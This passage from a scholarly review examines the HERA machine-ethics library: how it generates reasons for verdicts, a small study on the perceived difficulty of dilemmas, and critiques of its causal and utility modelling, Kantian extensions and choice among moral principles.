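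Their example is refraining in the symmetric trolley problem, where person 1 dies and person 2 survives. Under do-no-harm, refraining is permissible if two requirements hold:

- Refraining does not cause person 1's death, or that death is not bad.
- Refraining does not cause person 2's survival, or that survival is not bad.

Taking one half of each requirement gives four combinations, which are the prime implicants. Person 1's death is bad in the model, which rules out two of them and leaves two sufficient reasons. One is that refraining causes neither the death nor the survival. The other is that refraining does not cause the death and the survival is not bad.

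The two requirements are the prime implicates. Person 1's death is bad, so the first requirement holds only because refraining does not cause that death, and HERA shortens it to this necessary reason. HERA leaves the second requirement unchanged because both of its halves are true.

Some of these reasons would sound strange to a person, since few people would defend refraining as permissible by pointing out that person 2's survival is not bad. HERA can therefore look for necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient reason, an idea adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. The only reason that meets both conditions is the natural one, that refraining does not cause the death of person 1.

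The program explains why an act is forbidden by negating the formula and repeating the procedure. Pulling the lever is impermissible because person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it, and each of these facts is also a necessary reason. The filter fails if pulling the lever would kill two people. Either death would be enough to forbid the act, so removing one would not change the verdict. No necessary reason is then part of a sufficient one, and HERA has to fall back on the unfiltered reasons.

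More complex principles produce far more reasons. Möllney's program returned twelve necessary reasons, unranked, for why double effect permits shooting down the hijacked plane. One was that the passengers' deaths do not cause the building to survive, which is true but much less relevant than the fact that their deaths do not cause the 500 people inside to survive. Möllney concluded that users would need to know both the model and the principle to follow such output. A revised program grouped related statements, so a reason under do-no-harm covered both whether the act causes something and whether that thing is bad. This made the reasons easier to follow, although the output also included statements that consequences do not cause themselves.

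Lindner and Möllney also doubt whether principles always supply the right sort of reason. They cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. "Visiting you causes no harm" may be a correct justification, but the friend would hope to hear that the visitor cares.

### Does causal structure predict difficulty?

In the boat case, unlike the other three, the utilitarian and Pareto principles both permit only intervening. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, tested whether people find such dilemmas easier. They predicted that a decision is harder when intervening kills someone who would otherwise have lived than when the people it kills would have died anyway.

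Sixty people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk compared three dilemmas. Two were the switch case and the boat case. In the third, doctors can treat a pregnant woman so that her triplets live and she dies, or leave her untreated so that she lives and the triplets die. This has the same structure as the switch case, with three lives in place of five. Participants saw the dilemmas in pairs and chose the harder decision in each pair, assuming that they should aim to save lives. They then rated how much harder it was on a scale from 0 to 100.

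| Pair | Choices of the harder decision |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and switch | 30 and 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 and 22 |
| Switch and boat | 44 and 16 |

The choices follow the predicted pattern. The difference between the switch and the boat is clear, with a reported p-value of at most 0.001. The difference between the pregnancy and the boat is weaker. Kuhnert and colleagues report it as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided test on a split of 38 to 22 gives about 0.052. The even split in the first pair fits the prediction of equal difficulty, though a sample of 60 could easily miss a moderate difference. The ratings on the 100-point scale showed no significant differences.

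A larger problem is that the boat was the only dilemma of the supposedly easier kind. Kuhnert and colleagues had modelled the hijacked plane as a second one but left it out of these comparisons. The boat also differs from the other dilemmas in its setting and in how the victim dies, so the experiment cannot show that causal structure caused the difference. The instruction to aim at saving lives may also have contributed, since it favours the option that is best for everyone in the boat and leaves less to deliberate about.

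Kuhnert and colleagues called the results preliminary and asked for a replication with larger samples and better-balanced materials. A conference abstract by Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2018), *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision*, describes the same 60-person experiment and adds no data. The 2017 HERA paper nevertheless cites the study as showing that the two principles disagree in exactly the cases people rate as difficult, which is much more than three comparisons can support.

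## Where the formalization goes wrong, and what critics say

Few critics have discussed HERA by name. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* objected in 2020 that people have to build its models by hand, and a 2026 paper objects to its treatment of Kant. Most other criticism concerns machine ethics in general. But HERA's definitions are precise enough that anyone can change a detail of a published example and work out the new verdict, and doing so reveals several of the more serious problems.

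### Splitting one fact in two

In the 2019 footbridge model, the do-no-instrumental-harm verdict seems more robust than the deontological one, because it comes from a causal test rather than from the −1 that the modeller assigned to the push. But that test relies on a single fact, "dead on the track", which combines a harm with the thing that stops the trolley.

Suppose the modeller uses two variables instead, one for where the man is and one for whether he is alive. The push puts him on the track and kills him, and the trolley reaches the five only if he is still on the bridge. His death has utility −1 and his position has utility 0. To test whether his death is a means, one deletes it from the effects of the push and runs the plan again. The man is then alive on the track, his body still stops the trolley, and the five survive. By the published definition, his death is therefore not a means,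 so do-no-instrumental-harm permits the push. His being on the track is a means, but it does not violate the principle because it is not bad.

If the push is also neutral in itself, double effect permits it too, because the goal contains something good and nothing bad, and the total is −1 + 5 = 4. Do-no-harm still forbids it, because the man would have lived without the push.

The more detailed model is arguably the better one. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) criticizes trolley models in which the lever kills people directly, and recommends that actions affect the trolley's movement, which then determines who dies. It names other researchers' models, but HERA's 2017 equation c₁ := a₁ has the same form. If the footbridge case were modeled as the paper recommends, the man would be killed by the trolley rather than by the push. His death would then not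 be an effect of any action in the plan, so there would be no effect to delete, and again the death would not count as a means.

Philosophers call this the closeness problem. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined cavers trapped by rising water behind a large man stuck in the exit. They have a stick of dynamite, and might claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and that his death is a side effect. Foot found this absurd, but asked how close a harm must be to what the agent intends before it counts as intended. HERA has no measure of closeness, so it treats two facts as separate whenever the modeller gives them separate variables.

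The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves someone in something that serves the agent's goal and will foreseeably harm that person. A HERA modeller could imitate this by giving "the man is on the track" a negative utility, but would have to notice the problem first. The means would then include a bad fact, which would restore the original verdict.

Lindner and Möllney accept that verdicts depend on the model as well as the principle. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) offer a stronger defence of formal models generally. They argue that people cannot properly debate the choice of model until someone has made the causal structure explicit. In one of their examples, a self-driving car hits a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision. The manufacturer's model contains two options, hitting the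 fence or doing nothing. Bob's model adds a third, alerting him so that he can steer clear. The two models lead to different verdicts on how the car wronged him, and the extra option shows where the two sides disagree. This argument supports using HERA as an aid to discussion, but gives less support for using it in a robot that has to act on a single model.

### Where zero lies on the scale

In the switch case, Lindner and colleagues give each death −1 and each survival 1. Another modeller might count only the deaths and give survival 0. Applying the 2017 definitions to both versions gives these results:

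| | Survival counts as 1 per person | Survival counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total if the bystander throws the switch | 4 | −1 |
| Total if the bystander refrains | −4 | −5 |
| Utilitarian verdict on throwing | permitted | permitted |
| Double-effect verdict on throwing | permitted | forbidden |

The utilitarian verdict stays the same because −1 is still better than −5. Throwing the switch now fails two conditions of double effect. The bystander no longer intends anything good, since the survival of the five is neutral, and the consequences add up to less than 0. The 2019 version forbids throwing the switch for the same reasons.

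Utilitarianism depends only on the differences between outcomes, and the new scoring halves them all without changing how the outcomes rank. Double effect also depends on a zero point that separates good from bad, and the definitions do not specify where to put it. It is reasonable to reply that a rescue has to count as good, since the principle concerns agents who pursue something good. But the modeller then has to choose the numbers with double effect in mind, which weakens the idea of testing one neutral description against several principles.

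Beckers and colleagues make a similar choice explicitly. In their definition, an event harms someone only if it causes an outcome below a "default utility", which can vary with the context. For example, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

The last condition of the 2019 version counts unrelated deaths, which is why it forbade the pond rescue. It can also forbid throwing the switch. Four unrelated deaths are enough, because they reduce the total from 4 to 0 and the condition requires a total above 0.

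The same condition can also be far too lenient. Suppose an agent diverts a trolley away from one person and onto a track where it kills five. Pulling the lever is morally neutral, the agent's goal is to save the one, and the deaths are a side effect. The 2017 version forbids this because the caused utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4. In the 2019 version, adding ten people who were never in danger to the model raises the total to 10 + 1 − 5 = 6, so double effect permits killing five people to save one.

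A simple repair is to subtract the total that would have resulted from doing nothing. In the lever case that total is 10 − 1 + 5 = 14, so the plan scores 6 − 14 = −8 and fails. The pond rescue scores −9 − (−11) = 2 and passes.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Lindner and Bentzen themselves point out a weakness in the but-for test. An agent shoots someone who is about to die from poison taken a minute earlier. Let s be the shot, p the poisoning and d the death, with d := s ∨ p. If an intervention makes s false, the victim still dies, so the shot is not a but-for cause of the death. Lindner and Bentzen note that the death has a but-for cause, the disjunction "shot or poisoned", but HERA's definition does not allow disjunctions as causes.

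Do-no-harm permits the shot if it causes no other harm. Double effect can permit it even if the shooter wants the victim dead. Suppose the shooter also earns a fee, worth 1, for firing, and the modeller treats the shot as neutral in itself. The 2017 conditions cover only consequences that the act causes, so they leave out the intended death, which the formalization doesn't count as caused by the shot. The fee is the intended good and makes the total positive, so the shot passes all five conditions.

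Cases like this, in which one cause acts before another can, are known as *preemption*. Halpern's fuller definition of causation, which Beckers and colleagues use, handles them by letting the tester hold some facts at their actual values. For the poisoning, this requires one more variable, k, for whether the poison does the killing:

- k := p ∧ ¬s (the poison kills the victim if the agent does not shoot first)
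- d := s ∨ k (the victim dies from the shot or from the poison)

The agent did shoot, so k is false in the actual case. If one holds k false and makes s false, the victim lives, and the shot counts as a cause. The original equation has no k to hold fixed, so a better definition alone is not enough.

Halpern's fuller definition can be applied to the boat case without adding a variable. One can hold "the boat does not sink" fixed and undo the throwing. The heaviest person then survives, so throwing is a cause of the death after all. Do-no-harm would forbid the throwing, and the seven principles would no longer agree. Double effect would still permit it, since the death is not a means and the total is −1 + 3 = 2.

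The fuller definition also has odd results. Beckers and colleagues describe an officer who can order two soldiers to shoot someone. One of them is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so the person dies whether or not the officer gives the order. Under the fuller definition, the order is plausibly a cause of the death, but so is the officer's silence, which seems wrong. Under HERA's test neither is a cause, so it gives the right result only for silence.

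Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing what happened with the result of a default action, such as giving no treatment. They consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but only the second kills people who would otherwise have lived, and its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient. Outcome totals do not reflect this difference. But the basic measure is itself a but-for comparison, so shooting the poisoned victim would count as harmless if the default were not to shoot. For more complicated cases, Richens and colleagues provide another measure that accounts for the causal path.

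### Who is harmed

The 2017 models record harms but not who suffers them. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged that this matters when the person harmed also benefits. Suppose a surgeon amputates a patient's leg to save the patient's life. The loss of the leg is a means to the patient's survival, so HERA's double-effect principle forbids the operation. The model would be the same if the surgeon took one person's leg to save someone else.

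Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian version of 2018 adds a list of people and records whether each action or consequence affects each person positively or negatively. It replaces intentions with goals and does without utilities. Its aim is to capture Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end:

- An action treats a person as an *end* if at least one of its goals affects the person positively and none affects the person negatively.
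- It treats a person as a *means* if the action itself, or something it causes, affects the person and is a cause of one of the goals.
- It is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

These definitions permit an amputation that saves the patient's life and forbid one that saves only somebody else. They also help with the closeness problem. If the modeller records that landing on the track affects the man on the footbridge, pushing him treats him as a means, even if his death is a separate fact. He gains nothing from the goal, so the push is impermissible.

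Lindner and Bentzen also offer a stricter reading, in which an action treats someone as a means if any of its consequences affect them. Throwing the switch is also impermissible under this reading, because the person on the sidetrack gains nothing from the rescue of the five.

Even the milder reading is demanding. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, his act is impermissible, although everyone benefits. It becomes permissible if he also makes Alice's happiness a goal. Lindner and Bentzen accept that the same reasoning requires a taxi passenger to make the driver's earnings one of the goals of the trip.

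The basic rule also permits someone to ignore a drowning person, since ignoring people is not using them. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a requirement to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This covers the drowning case, but they leave unsolved Kant's example of a person, here called Bob, who wastes a talent. Becoming an artist and enjoying an idle life both benefit Bob, so the requirement favours neither. Adding an audience to the model would favour art, but for the wrong reason, because Kant regarded developing one's talents as a duty to oneself.

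Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that the approach rests on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". Lindner and Bentzen's own model of suicide illustrates this. Bob wants to die to escape pain, and the model forbids his suicide because his death, the goal, does not affect him positively. If a modeller changed one entry to record relief from pain as a positive effect of death, the same definitions would permit it, and the formalism does not determine which entry is correct.

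Olson formalizes a different statement of Kant's rule, which asks whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose acted the same way. Suppose Karli falsely promises to repay a loan to get money for travel. If everyone who wanted travel money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and Karli's would not work. Karli would be willing both that her promise works and that it does not, and Olson formally proves that this contradiction makes the promise impermissible. The proof needs no list of good and bad effects, but someone still has to supply facts about when people believe promises. Olson also admits that the result can depend on how the act is described. A murder described as destroying "a collection of cells" might pass the test, so Olson's method has a version of the modelling problem too.

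### Choosing among the principles

When HERA's principles disagree, the library does not determine which one to follow. Lindner and colleagues suggest asking a human, which suits a care robot deciding whether to lie, but a robot beside a runaway trolley may have no time to ask. Agreement among the principles is not a reliable guide either, because their unanimous verdict in the boat case depended on the but-for test.

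Their extension for uncertain values addresses a related problem. They illustrate it with Stuart Armstrong's puzzle "Cake or Death", in which a robot does not know whether it should bake people a cake or kill three of them. The robot starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination of cakes being good or bad (1 or −1) and the three deaths being good or bad (3 or −3). It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for condemnation.

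After both observations, the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad has probability 0.64. For each principle, the robot adds up the probabilities of the models in which that principle permits an action. In each cell below, the first number is for baking and the second for killing.

| Principle | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 |
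| Double effect | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.96, 0.36 |

Praise for the cake does not change the utilitarian figures, because killing might still be the better option. By the end, all three principles favour baking. But the method gives a separate figure for each principle and has no rule for combining them or for deciding how high a figure must be before the robot may act. It also treats approval as evidence of goodness, so if the robot first observed someone praising a death, the utilitarian figure for killing would rise from 0.50 to 0.80.

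Another approach is to adapt the robot to its context. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, including Lindner, built this into Juno, a program that uses HERA to run a smart home. A change of context alters the model but not the principle. For example, being able to see has a utility of 10 by default but 0 at night.

The two versions of Juno can still disagree. When noisy children disturb a parent who wants to watch television, the utilitarian version turns on a games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian version refuses, because it would be using the children for a goal that does not benefit them. It agrees to turn on the console if the parent wants to wrap the children's Christmas presents.

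The Kantian principle only rules actions out. On a quiet evening, a system using it alone is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights, so Dennis and colleagues let the utilitarian principle choose among the permitted actions. This works, but the designers chose which principle to apply first. Dennis and colleagues also proved, by checking every possible sequence of contexts, that both versions always evacuate the house in a fire. Such a proof shows that the program meets a requirement, which people still have to choose.

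Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, suggest one way to choose a principle. They argue that people should not delegate a task to a robot unless they reasonably believe it will respect their own moral and legal obligations. A robot that assists a doctor would then have to follow the doctor's duty to do no harm, even where a utilitarian calculation favoured something else. This works best in professions with settled duties, and would not help a bystander at the switch, whose duty is disputed.

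### Objections to machine ethics in general

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) objects that most systems in the field are implicitly tied to one moral theory or family of theories. For example, training a program with numerical rewards for outcomes tends to build in consequentialism. This objection applies less to HERA than to most systems, because HERA was designed to compare theories. But most of its principles use the same set of utilities, so a mistake in them can affect several verdicts at once.

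Olson supports programming ethics from the top down, starting from explicit principles, but criticizes how designers usually do it. They write rules such as "do not harm" and then have to foresee every exception, like a surgeon cutting into a willing patient. The rules also tend to leave out an agent's purposes, and a machine cannot question the rules it is given. HERA does represent purposes, but a robot that uses it still cannot revise its principles.

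*How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) discusses problems with using moral theories to design machines and proposes a virtue-based framework.

Hutler and colleagues argue that even a principle as simple as "do no harm" is difficult to build into a robot. The robot has to detect dangers around it, and its designers have to decide which kinds of harm count and how far its responsibility extends. In HERA, the modeller settles all of this before the program checks anything. Dennis and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own system. They ask whose values it captures and whom designers leave out when consulting people about those values.
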